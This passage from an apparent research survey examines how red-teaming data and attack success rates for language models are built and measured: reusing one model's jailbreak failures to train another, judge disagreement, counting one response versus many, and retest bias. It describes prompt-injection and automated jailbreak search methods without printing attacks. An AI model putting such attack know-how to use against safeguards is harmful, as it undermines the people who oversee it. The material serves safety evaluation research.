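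Changing the embedding model may not help. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested several text-distance measures on solutions to mathematics problems and found that none reliably distinguished a different approach from different wording. The result held across four embedding models. Attack prompts differ from mathematics solutions, but this distinction matters just as much for them.

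*AutoPI* (2026), which tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, deals with two further problems. Its generator writes attacks from a taxonomy, so high coverage of that taxonomy could simply reflect how the attacks were made. Coverage also rises with the number of attacks, just as a larger sample of responses reveals more rare failures.

AutoPI therefore compares methods at equal sample sizes and also measures variety by embedding distance, which doesn't depend on the taxonomy. It first replaces names, addresses and the attacker's goal with placeholders, so that changing these details doesn't count as variety. With one embedding model, the rival method PIMiner scored 0.53, slightly ahead of two versions of AutoPI at 0.48 to 0.50. This measure is also imperfect, because small changes in wording can still increase the distance.

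A taxonomy can reveal gaps only in the categories it lists. Gu and colleagues could report that environmental harm was almost absent from their data because they had included it as a category. If they had left it out, the share of categories reached would have been higher.

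## Using one model's selected data to train another

Labels are expensive and new models appear every few months, so a labelled dataset often stays in use after developers have replaced the model that selected it. The model that selected the dataset is called the acquisition model, and a different model later trained on it is called a successor model. The dataset reflects what was difficult for the acquisition model, which may differ from what is difficult for the successor.

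Safety developers face this problem each time they update a model. Zheng and colleagues warn that safety training for one version doesn't necessarily carry over to later versions, and ReSI collects new attacks against each version. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which describes the same loop, adds that new attacks can expose weaknesses introduced by earlier updates. But ReSI's training mix can also include examples from earlier safety training, so a model may still learn partly from its predecessors' failures.

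The label "failure" in safety data describes one model's response to a prompt, so it may be wrong for the next model. Most labels, such as "cat" on a photo, stay correct whichever model trains on them. *DataRx* (2026) argues that the importance of a safety example depends on both the safe response it provides and the model's current response to the prompt. Developers can keep the prompts and any expert-written answers for a new model, but they have to measure the rates of harmful responses again.

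### Borrowed, own and random data

A proper test of reuse involves training the successor three times on equal numbers of examples: once on examples selected by the acquisition model, once on examples the successor selected itself, and once on a random sample. Comparing the first result with the second shows how much performance is lost by reusing another model's selection, and comparing it with the third shows whether that selection is better than a random one.

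In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) ran this test on four datasets for text classification and two for entity tagging, a task in which a model marks the names of people, places and organisations. Their classifiers were a fairly simple model called a support vector machine (SVM) and two neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. Each acquisition model started with a random 2.5% of the pool and repeatedly requested labels for the examples it was least certain about. The results are averages over ten runs with different random starts.

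With labels for 20% of the pool, the LSTM had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | Random data | Chosen by the SVM | Chosen by the CNN | Chosen by the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 67.2 | 65.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 86.7 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| Types of question | 71.5 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| Product reviews | 68.0 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 66.3 |

On film reviews, the LSTM scored 2.1 points lower when trained on data selected by the SVM than when trained on random data, and data it selected itself gave no improvement over random. The subjectivity dataset is the clearest case of selected data suiting only the model that selected it, because the LSTM did better than random with its own selections and worse with those of the other models.

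The LSTM did better with data selected by another model than with random data in only 2 of 16 comparisons, counting results at both 10% and 20% of the pool. The SVM and the CNN each did so in 9 of 16. Lowell and colleagues also tried two other selection rules. Across all three rules, 37.5% of the datasets selected by another model gave better results than random data, compared with 60.9% of the datasets that models selected for themselves.

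The largest losses came from a rule that trains ten copies of a model on different samples and selects the examples on which they disagree. When the LSTM was trained on product reviews it had selected this way, its accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with randomly selected reviews. Training on the LSTM's selection lowered the SVM's accuracy by 7.9 points and the CNN's by 8.9. A developer who had tested the data only on the LSTM would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

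Entity tagging gave the opposite result. Data that another model selected by uncertainty beat random data in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.6 points, and tied in the eighth. Lowell and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a random sample contains few names to learn from, while a sentence full of unfamiliar names is useful to any tagger. Harmful responses are also rare, so safety data might behave the same way, but this is a guess.

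Lowell and colleagues point out that their own test is impractical because a developer must label a large random sample to find out whether active learning has worked, and active learning is meant to avoid that labeling. This matters less in a safety pipeline with an automated judge, which can label extra examples with little effort.

### Strong models can choose poor data for others

An older score for reusability, by Tomanek and Morik, takes the successor's gain over random data from borrowed examples, divides it by the gain from its own choices, and subtracts 1. A score of 0 means that borrowed data are as good as the successor's own, and −1 means that they are only as good as random data. The score fails if the successor's own choices don't beat random data. For the LSTM on film reviews it gives

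(65.1 − 67.2) / (67.0 − 67.2) − 1 = 9.5,

which looks like a triumph, although borrowing did harm.

In *General Reusability*, Hahn, Huseljic and colleagues drop the division. They average the gain or loss relative to random data over many known models, as a stand-in for future models that nobody can test yet. They tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, with acquisition models that each built up a set of 3,000 labels.

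A newer network, trained on the resulting datasets with standard training, reached 76.0% accuracy on randomly selected training data. It reached only 62.8% to 70.7% when trained on the datasets from the five acquisition setups whose own accuracy was highest, and 77.2% to 79.3% when trained on the five datasets with the best average reusability.

The most accurate acquisition models had been trained with a method that also uses unlabelled images. When the newer network was trained the same way, it did about as well on the data those models selected as on random data, and often slightly better. The damage therefore came largely from a mismatch in training methods. A safety team that changes its training method after selecting failures could run into the same problem, even if it keeps the same underlying model. However, the experiment covers only one image dataset.

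### What predicts a successful transfer

*On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) reports that transferring data between BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA was much more likely to help. The study covered 72 combinations of dataset, selection method, acquisition model and successor, with 20 random starts for each. Over the whole run of 1,500 labels, the transferred data did significantly better than random data in 40 combinations and significantly worse in 17. After the first 500 labels, it did better in 56 and worse in 5.

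Jelenić and colleagues suspected that training a successor model on data selected by an acquisition model works when the two models would have chosen similar examples. They compared the batch the acquisition model chose at each step with the batch the successor would have chosen at the same step of its own run. They paired each sentence in one batch with a sentence in the other so that the pairs were as similar in meaning as possible, then averaged the distances between paired sentences. Two batches can therefore count as close even if they have no sentence in common.

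A larger mismatch went with worse transfer on all four datasets, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlations ranged from −0.11 to −0.38, and even the strongest accounts for only about 14% of the variation in ranks.

The selection method affected the mismatch more than the pair of models did. Selecting purely by uncertainty gave worse results than random data in 11 of 24 transfers, while BADGE, which combines uncertainty with variety, did so in only 2. Jelenić and colleagues offer an explanation. If one example is uncertain, its neighbours usually are too, so selecting purely by uncertainty fills a batch from a small patch along the boundary between classes, and different models start with different patches. A varied batch covers the whole boundary, which is roughly the same for all three models. After enough labels, the patches also cover the whole boundary, which would explain why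 the disadvantage faded.

### Why no selection suits every successor

Van Tulder (2012) argues in *Sample reusability in importance-weighted active learning* that no selection rule can guarantee good data for every successor model. When the number of labels is fixed, a rule that takes more examples from one region of the data than a random sample would on average must take fewer from another. A successor whose accuracy depends on that second region can then learn more from the random sample.

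In van Tulder's example, the data lie along a line in four groups, labeled plus, minus, plus and minus, that hold 1%, 49%, 49% and 1% of the points. The acquisition model can split the line at only one place, and it does best by splitting it between the two large groups. It misclassifies both small groups whichever points are labeled, so there is little reason for it to request labels from them. A more flexible successor could classify all four groups correctly, but it needs labels from the small ones. In simulations, such a successor did worse with data the acquisition model had selected than with randomly selected data, especially when there were few labels.

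Beygelzimer and colleagues suggested that their importance weights would make selected data reusable. The weights correct the average, but they can't add missing examples. Suppose a rule draws from a small group 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, and gives each of those points a weight of 10. With 100 labels, a random sample has a 63% chance of including at least one point from the group, while the selected data have a 10% chance. When a point from the group appears, it counts as ten, so an unusual one can distort the result. Van Tulder built a dataset with scattered outliers to show this. With 1,000 examples available, one successor's error was 3.7% with weighted selection and 2.3% with random sampling.

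The argument correctly rules out a guarantee, but a single bad pairing of model and problem is enough to do that, however rare such pairings are. On five existing datasets, van Tulder found that some successor models did better with data selected by another model than with random data, some did worse, and some did about the same.

The argument also assumes that the random sample is the same size as the selected one. A developer who adds random examples to the selected ones can restore some of the missing detail, but this requires more labels. The argument further assumes that the successor loses more in the neglected regions than it gains in the favoured ones. That is less likely when the favoured region contains rare harms, because a random sample would include few or none of them. The successor is more likely to do worse on ordinary requests, which it would refuse too often.

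Van Tulder also looked for conditions that would guarantee that one model's selected data can be reused to train another. At a minimum, the acquisition model must be able to represent every solution the successor can, and the successor must be able to represent the acquisition model's best solution. But developers usually want to reuse data in the opposite case, where the successor is larger and more capable than the model it replaces.

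### Small language models choosing for large ones

Small language models often select training data well for larger ones. The main reason to use them is that scoring a large pool of data with a large model takes a lot of compute. *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* (2024), an early test, used a model with 350 million parameters to select examples of instructions and answers for one with 13 billion. The larger model's win rate in head-to-head comparisons was 1.4 points lower than when it selected its own data. When a model with 2.7 billion parameters made the selection, the win rate did not drop.

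Matching the larger model's own choices is a weak standard if those choices are poor. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested selection methods on pools of up to 5.8 million examples and found that many recent methods did worse than random selection.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) compares training Llama 2 7B on instruction data chosen by smaller models, by Llama 2 7B itself, and at random. The models chose data with a method called LESS, which picks examples that would affect training in the same way as examples of the target task. Data chosen by Pythia-160M, the weakest of the small models, did no better than random data on several tasks. Data chosen by Llama 3.2 3B did better than the 7B model's own choices on three of five tasks. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the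 same pattern in four model families, with larger selectors generally choosing better data and a small selector sometimes choosing better data than the target model.

A model's family may matter as well as its size. In *SPICE* (2026), Qwen2-7B did worse when trained on data chosen by LLaMA2-7B, a model of the same size from another company, than on data it chose itself. When small models from the same family chose the data, even models with more than 70 billion parameters did at least as well as they did when trained on the full dataset. The cross-family result comes from one pair of models, so it is only a reason for caution about using data chosen by a model from another family.

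Other experiments test whether a small model ranks whole datasets in the same order as a large one. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the rankings from models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.82, though the comparison was run only once. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) shows that training the small model with a very low learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, brings its rankings closer to the large model's. For pretraining, the stage before a model learns to follow instructions, *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that data chosen by small models clearly beat random data. The benefit began to shrink only when the small model used about a quarter of the larger model's compute.

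None of these experiments selected data by looking for harmful responses. *SEAL* (2024) addresses safety more directly by training a selector to pick fine-tuning data that won't undo a model's existing safety training. A selector trained on a small model can also be used for a larger one. But *SEAL* filters out harmful data instead of collecting failures, so it doesn't show whether one model's failures make good training data for another.

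### Attack prompts found on another model

The most direct safety evidence comes from Yun and colleagues, who collected sets of 1,024 attack prompts using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the target and then trained nine other models on them. They compared several ways of collecting the prompts, including these:

- **Imitation:** a model wrote prompts in the style of a few published examples, without learning from the target's responses.
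- **Narrow search:** the older reinforcement-learning method, which tended to settle on a few kinds of attack.
- **Broad search:** Active Attacks, which retrains the target during the search.

The table shows the percentage of test attacks that each model resisted after training:

| Model trained | Imitation | Narrow search | Broad search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (acquisition model) | 49.2 | 89.3 | 99.3 |
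| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 | 64.7 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 61.9 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.1 | 71.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3 | 56.2 | 98.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.8 | 70.5 | 99.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84.6 | 85.8 | 98.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.4 | 91.0 | 99.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.9 | 88.7 | 99.4 |

The narrow search's prompts worked well for the model it had searched. For the three larger Qwen models, they did worse than the imitated prompts, which were not based on any model's failures. These differences may be noise, because the results for those three models had standard deviations of roughly 8 to 17 points over three runs. The broad search's prompts worked on every successor, with a standard deviation of less than 2 points. As with BADGE, variety seems to have made the data more reusable.

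However, the test favours the broad search. All the test attacks came from methods aimed at the same small Qwen model, and some came from Active Attacks itself. If Llama-3.3-70B has a weakness that the small model lacks, attacks that exploit it would probably appear in neither the training data nor the test. The experiment also doesn't measure over-refusal or include a random sample of prompts.

It also doesn't include successors trained on their own failures and tested on the same attacks. In a separate experiment, Yun and colleagues ran the narrow search directly against Llama-3.2-3B, and the trained model resisted 90.8% of attacks, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on borrowed prompts. The two experiments used different test attacks, so the gap may not be due to borrowing. No one appears to have compared borrowed, own and random data together on safety prompts. Gupta and colleagues'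 8B and 3B models, which were each trained on their own failures from the same 5,000 prompts, would be an easy place to start.

### Shared failures and peculiar ones

Whether the acquisition model's failures help train a successor depends largely on how many of them the successor shares. Suppose each model fails on 100 prompts from a pool of 1,000, and 60 of those failures are shared. Training the successor on the acquisition model's failures would cover 60 of its own, while training it on 100 random prompts would cover about 10. The acquisition model's failures cover more of the successor's failures than a random sample would as long as the two models share more than the 10 expected by chance.

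The successor already answers the other 40 borrowed prompts safely, so training on them corrects little, and without harmless lookalikes alongside them it may add to over-refusal. A more serious problem is that the borrowed data can't include any of the 40 failures unique to the successor. A random sample of 100 prompts would include about four of them.

Some evidence suggests that language models share many failures. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a system that learns which kinds of test prompt are most likely to expose a failure. The researchers trained it against either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-70B, then used it on the other model without retraining. One version kept 86% of the success rate it would have had if trained directly on the new model, and another kept 98%. The models differ greatly in size and come from different companies, so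 the overlap is encouraging. However, a high success rate shows that the system found many failures in the new model, not how many kinds of failure it missed.

A developer with an old set of attack prompts can run them on the successor and see which still work. This separates the failures both models share from those only the old model has, and it requires only generating new responses and having the judge grade them. Finding failures that only the successor has, including any that its own training introduced, requires a new search against the successor.

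## What failure rates from an adaptive search measure

Each new search also produces a new failure rate, which developers compare with the last one. The comparison can mislead even when the judge makes no mistakes, because the rate depends on the search as well as the model. In the earlier pool of 1,000 prompts, the model fails 1% of the time on 900 easy prompts and 40% of the time on 100 hard ones. If a search draws 100 prompts at random, enough to show which kind is hard, and only hard ones after that, the expected failure rate is about 22% after 200 tests and about 36% after 1,000. The model hasn't changed, and its true failure rate is still 4.9%. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that CART's failure rates describe what the search found, not how often failures happen in deployment.

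Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that it means little until somebody has specified the quantity it estimates. That takes four decisions:

- **Goals:** which harmful requests the test covers, and how often each kind comes up.
- **Conditions:** what the attacker knows and can do, and how the target model is set up.
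- **Success criterion:** what makes a response a failure.
- **Counting:** how the results of several attempts at one goal combine into a single success or failure.

If two studies decide these four things differently, their rates estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Even if two studies agree on all four, their prompts or judges may fit the definition badly.

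### One response or at least one of many

A reported failure rate can depend heavily on how failures are counted. If a model fails on 1% of its responses to a prompt, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1% with a single response and 98% with 392 responses.

The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two attack methods on a Llama 2 model. The first method drew 392 responses to each prompt and in effect needed only one of them to be harmful, while the second drew just one. The study reported attack success rates of 89% for the first and 31% for the second, and concluded that the first was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the two rates can't be used to tell which method is better.

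They then tested how much the method of counting successes affects the measured rate. They gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings, most of which varied how randomly the model chose words, and drew 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. When they counted one response per prompt, the attack success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The rate climbed as the settings became more random when they counted a prompt as a success if at least one of its 49 responses was harmful.

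The two measures diverged because randomness spread the failures over more prompts. Many prompts failed less often than before, while others that had practically never failed began to fail occasionally. Suppose 20 out of 100 prompts always fail and the rest never do. The share of prompts that fail at least once is then 20%, however many responses the developer draws. If all 100 prompts instead fail 20% of the time, that share is still 20% with one response per prompt, but practically 100% with 49.

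In a second experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues used 160 prompts from a large comparison of attack methods. That comparison had reported that 31% of the plain prompts succeeded on the smaller Llama 2 model, with one response each. When Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses to each plain prompt, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best attack method in the original study, which also had about 50 tries per goal, reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the attacks' apparent advantage over plain prompts may have come from the number of tries.

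Both ways of counting are valid. Sampling one response per prompt is closer to what an ordinary user gets, while counting any prompt that fails at least once in 50 responses is closer to what a persistent attacker can get. But readers often can't tell which method produced a failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Four of 328 prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. It reports only that about half the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, so the overall share could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.1%.

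Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100, because the prompts depend on one another. By this standard, CART's 99-round run is a single trial. To find out how much of its result was luck, someone would have to rerun the whole search with a different random seed.

Kaur also explains why a high success rate is weak evidence on its own. If a campaign draws at least one harmful response from 90% of dangerous models and also from 90% of acceptably safe ones, its result can't help anyone distinguish the two. If it succeeds against 90% of the dangerous models but only 10% of the safe ones, a developer can learn a good deal from running it just once.

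### Prompts and judges that don't fit the definition

A failure rate is also misleading if the "harmful" prompts aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the 160 prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They also compared the ten prompts in the political category with the OpenAI policy those prompts were supposed to test. Answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering the other two would be fine. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models and had taken them as a sign of weak safeguards.

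An adaptive search would raise the rate further, because it favours categories in which the judge flags many responses.

Judges add errors of their own. For one response per prompt, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected score as

expected score = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

In their example, two systems both fail 50% of the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses but makes a different mix of errors on each. On the first system's responses, the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16%, which gives a score of 46%. On the second system's responses, the rates are 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The second system therefore looks considerably less safe, although the two are equally safe.

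When failures are rare, false positives can make up most of the measured failure rate, as they can with the training data in late rounds. Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and training cuts the true failure rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. The measured rate falls by less than half, from 1.89% to 1.09%.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much real judges disagree. They applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses to one kind of attack, half from a Llama 2 model and half from a Llama 3 model. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One researcher also labelled every response by hand and found similar rates for the two models, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

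Two of the evaluators ranked the models in opposite orders. One gave Llama 2 a failure rate of 4.4% and Llama 3 a rate of 1.9%, partly because it missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews. The other gave Llama 2 3.5% and Llama 3 7.7%, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. Only the second gap was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

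The failure rate also depends on the cut-off. On one judge's scale from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as ReSI does, gave 1.3%. The hand labels come from a single person, so they are a point of reference more than a ground truth. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none, so readers of those 23 cannot tell whether the evaluator suited the question.

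### Improvement on retest without any change

Selecting prompts because the model failed on them creates a false improvement when the developer tests them again. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 prompts, and the model fails on each of them 10% of the time. The developer samples one response to each prompt, sees about 100 failures, and makes those 100 prompts the safety test, so the initial failure rate on the test is 100% by construction. Rerunning the same model on the test would produce only about 10 failures, so a training run that changed nothing would appear to have removed 90% of them.

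Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The 100 prompts failed the first test by chance and were no more dangerous than the other 900, so their failure rate fell when they were tested again.

The effect is smaller when some prompts really are more dangerous than others. If each prompt has its own failure rate ρ, the expected failure rate on retest is

Σρ² / Σρ,

where the sums run over the whole pool. In the pool of 900 easy and 100 hard prompts, about 16 of the 49 prompts expected to fail the first time would fail again on retest, nearly all of them hard. The unchanged model has "improved" from 100% to 33%. Drawing many responses per prompt before selecting shrinks the effect further, because a prompt that fails 40 times out of 64 didn't get there by luck.

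*Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary benchmarks. It follows individual questions across two pairs of language models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. Scores rose on most questions that looked hard in the earlier results and fell on most that looked easy. Regression to the mean accounts for only part of this. The subjects in which scores fell differed between the families, which wouldn't be expected if chance were the only cause.

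A developer can avoid the false improvement by rerunning the old model on the selected prompts and using those responses as the baseline. If the old model fails on 10 of the 100 prompts in the rerun and the newly trained model fails on 5, the estimated failure rate falls from 10% to 5%. With so few failures, even that drop could be due to chance.

### Tests that are unfair to the model that selected them

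A fresh baseline removes the effect of luck, but the test is still biased against the model whose failures were used to build it. Suppose, as in the discussion of reuse, that two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts and have 60 failures in common. Suppose also that each prompt either always fails or never does, so luck plays no part. On a test made from the first model's failures, the first model fails 100% of the time and the second 60%. On a test made from the second model's failures, the rates are reversed. The models are equally safe on the full pool, so their ranking depends entirely on which model's failures make up the test.

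In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this with 18 language models and four datasets on inference and common-sense reasoning. They took each model in turn as the "adversary" and trained simple classifiers on its internal representation of the examples. They then removed every test example these classifiers usually got right and tested all 18 models on the rest.

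The remaining examples were hard for every model. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing would give about 33%. The filtering hurt the adversary most. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, models dropped several places in the ranking when the test had been filtered using them, and none rose. The tested models came from separate training runs from those used for filtering, so the disadvantage comes from the underlying model and would probably persist after a round of fine-tuning.

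The ranking of the other models was also unstable. Phang and colleagues suggest this is partly because the scores were packed between 35% and 45%, where a handful of different answers can reorder the models. Stronger adversaries also left behind more of the examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so comparisons between models came to depend on the most contentious labels. Safety labels are often contentious as well, and a search for failures may collect borderline cases in the same way.

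These models were small by current standards and weren't doing safety tasks, but the logic still applies. OpenAI's remark that older GPT models could be expected to do worse than GPT-6 Astra on prompts written to break those older models follows the same logic. OpenAI also reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production traffic and human red-teaming. If Sol or its close relatives helped to select those requests, part of Astra's lead comes from the selection. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure a dataset's difficulty.

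### Training and test prompts from the same search

The bias changes direction when a model trains on prompts from the same search that supplies its test. Suppose a search produces 1,000 successful prompts that are variations on 20 ideas, with 50 prompts each. The developer sets aside 200 at random for testing and trains on the rest. Nearly every idea will have about 40 prompts in the training data and 10 in the test. A model that learns to refuse those 20 ideas can get a perfect score and still be just as vulnerable to ideas the search didn't find.

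Holding out whole ideas makes a harder test, for example by training on 16 and testing on 4. All 20 still come from one search, however, and share its habits. The variations also make the test less informative than its size suggests. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × c,

where m is the number of prompts per idea and c is the correlation between results within an idea. With 10 prompts per idea and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 200 test prompts carry about as much information as 105 unrelated ones.

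ReSI's results may show the effect. After training, attacks from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training prompts, hardly ever worked on the Qwen and Ministral models. X-Teaming, which wasn't used in training, still succeeded nearly a third of the time across all four models. Familiarity may not explain the whole gap, because X-Teaming's attacks run over several turns and may be harder to resist.

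Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added a note clarifying which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the training. It also cautioned in the note that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

A test set becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use it to choose between models, even if it never enters the training data. Suppose developers test 20 candidate models, each with a true attack success rate of 10%, on the same 128 requests and keep the one with the lowest score. That model's expected score is about 5.4%, purely by luck. If developers select models using the same requests in later rounds, the candidates gradually adapt to those particular requests.

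*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large this effect can be, using simulated data. Each data point had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst had 10,000 points for training and another 10,000 held out for testing. The analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the same held-out points. The classifier scored over 63% on those points but did no better than guessing on fresh data.

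Their remedy puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst submits a question, such as the accuracy of a new classifier, and the algorithm compares the answers from the training and held-out data. If they are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and counts this against a fixed limit. When the limit is reached, the analyst needs new data. In the simulation, this kept the reported accuracy within about four percentage points of 50%.

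The guarantee from Dwork and colleagues' method covers only the distribution that the held-out data came from. In a safety pipeline with 128 reserved attack prompts, the method could keep the measured failure rate accurate for attacks from the same distribution, but not for other attacks.

### People the threat model leaves out

A threat model describes the harms, attacks and settings that a test is meant to cover. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that several studies of automated red-teaming compare how well people and programs search a list of harms that developers wrote in advance. A harm that isn't on the list doesn't count for either side. In these studies, automated red-teaming found more failures than people did, at lower cost, and Gaikwad is replying to some readers who took that as a sign that human testers were no longer needed. Gaikwad uses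 the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a threat model is written for and the population that uses the system.

Other fields have made the same mistake. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and traced almost all of it to faulty implementation and human procedure. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a finger, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

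To check for a gap in a language model, Gaikwad machine-translated HarmBench requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None of the 75 responses in English was unsafe. Each of the other five languages had between five and eight unsafe responses out of 75, for a total of 35 in 375.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it may come from labelling errors rather than harmful responses. A small automated classifier labelled the responses, and nobody who speaks the languages checked them. By the formula for judge error, a classifier with a false positive rate of 9% in these languages and 0% in English would produce about the same result from a model that never failed. Gaikwad treats the experiment as proof that a gap exists and does not rely on any single percentage.

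Gaikwad argues more broadly that automation can't close the gap, because searching an English-centred list more thoroughly won't reveal that the list is English-centred. The experiment is a reason to soften this claim, because once someone had thought to look beyond English, the rest was automated with a translation program, a classifier and about two hours on a laptop. People with local knowledge are more clearly needed for harms that have no English counterpart to translate, such as those that depend on local slang, religion or politics.

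Developers could also add failures to the list as users report them. Gaikwad accepts that this helps but notes that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so the reports also have a coverage gap. Gaikwad writes that the argument would fail if an automated attacker limited to an English-centred list found local harms as often as local testers do.

Kaur shows that a test with no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment unless something links the test requests to those in deployment. The model might always fail on a kind of request that is common in use but almost absent from the test. Kaur also compared two popular attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Attack prompts can be expected to differ from ordinary queries,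 and the comparison does not show whether they resemble real attacks, since no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

### Proving that a fault exists

Many red-teamers would reply that they aren't trying to measure a rate. They want to show that a fault exists so that someone can fix it, and one reproducible example is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues agree. They exempt this kind of red-teaming from their argument and say it can reveal problems nobody had thought of.

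The reply is right about discovery, because a failure found by a biased search is just as real, and the bias may be the reason anyone found it. Kaur estimates that if a testing procedure has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by about 100. When the behaviour is rare, a search that finds nothing hardly changes those odds.

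But an example of a failure is very weak evidence of how often a model fails, and can even be evidence for a lower rate. Suppose a developer tests 520 random prompts to decide whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, and finds one failure. This proves that the fault exists, but a rate of 1% would usually produce about five failures, so by Kaur's formula the result favours the lower rate by almost seven to one.

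A single example needs a success criterion, just as a rate does. Wan and colleagues describe a Llama 3 model that answered a request for a fake news story with an absurd tale about pirates. Two evaluators flagged the tale as violent, and two others treated it as parody. Whether it shows a fault in the model depends on what the red team had decided to count as a successful attack.

Failure rates matter again once a developer claims to have fixed the fault. If the model used to fail on a prompt 10% of the time, one safe response after training is almost no evidence of a fix, because the old model would have given one 90% of the time. The old model's chance of giving only safe responses falls below 5% only after 29 responses, and those responses test only that prompt.

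## Estimating the true failure rate from selected tests

If a developer knows each prompt's probability of selection, they can often estimate the true failure rate from the selected tests by weighting each result in inverse proportion to that probability. This method is called inverse-probability weighting or importance weighting.

In the pool of 1,000 prompts, the model fails on 40% of its responses to 100 hard prompts and 1% of its responses to 900 easy ones. The selector spends 80% of its draws on the hard prompts, so each hard prompt has a 0.8% chance of coming up on a given draw, and each easy prompt has a chance of about 0.022%. If the selector drew at random, every prompt would have a 0.1% chance. The weight is the random chance divided by the actual one:

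w = (1/N) / q = 1/(Nq),

where N is the number of prompts in the pool and q is the selection probability. A hard prompt gets a weight of 0.125 and an easy one 4.5.

In 100 draws, the developer can expect 32 failures from hard prompts and 0.2 from easy ones, which gives a plain average of 32.2%. The weighted average is

(32 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 4.5) / 100 = (4 + 0.9) / 100 = 4.9%,

which is the true rate. The weights depend only on the selection rule, so they stay correct when the model changes. After the further training in the earlier example, which halved the plain average to 16.6%, the same weights give 4.7%, again the true rate.

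### Drawing each prompt only once

These weights assume that the selector can draw the same prompt twice. Most pipelines test a prompt and move on, so the remaining pool shrinks and its mix changes. Farquhar and colleagues show that the simple weights then give a biased estimate, even with a very large number of draws. Their solution is the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which gives draw number m the weight

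v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

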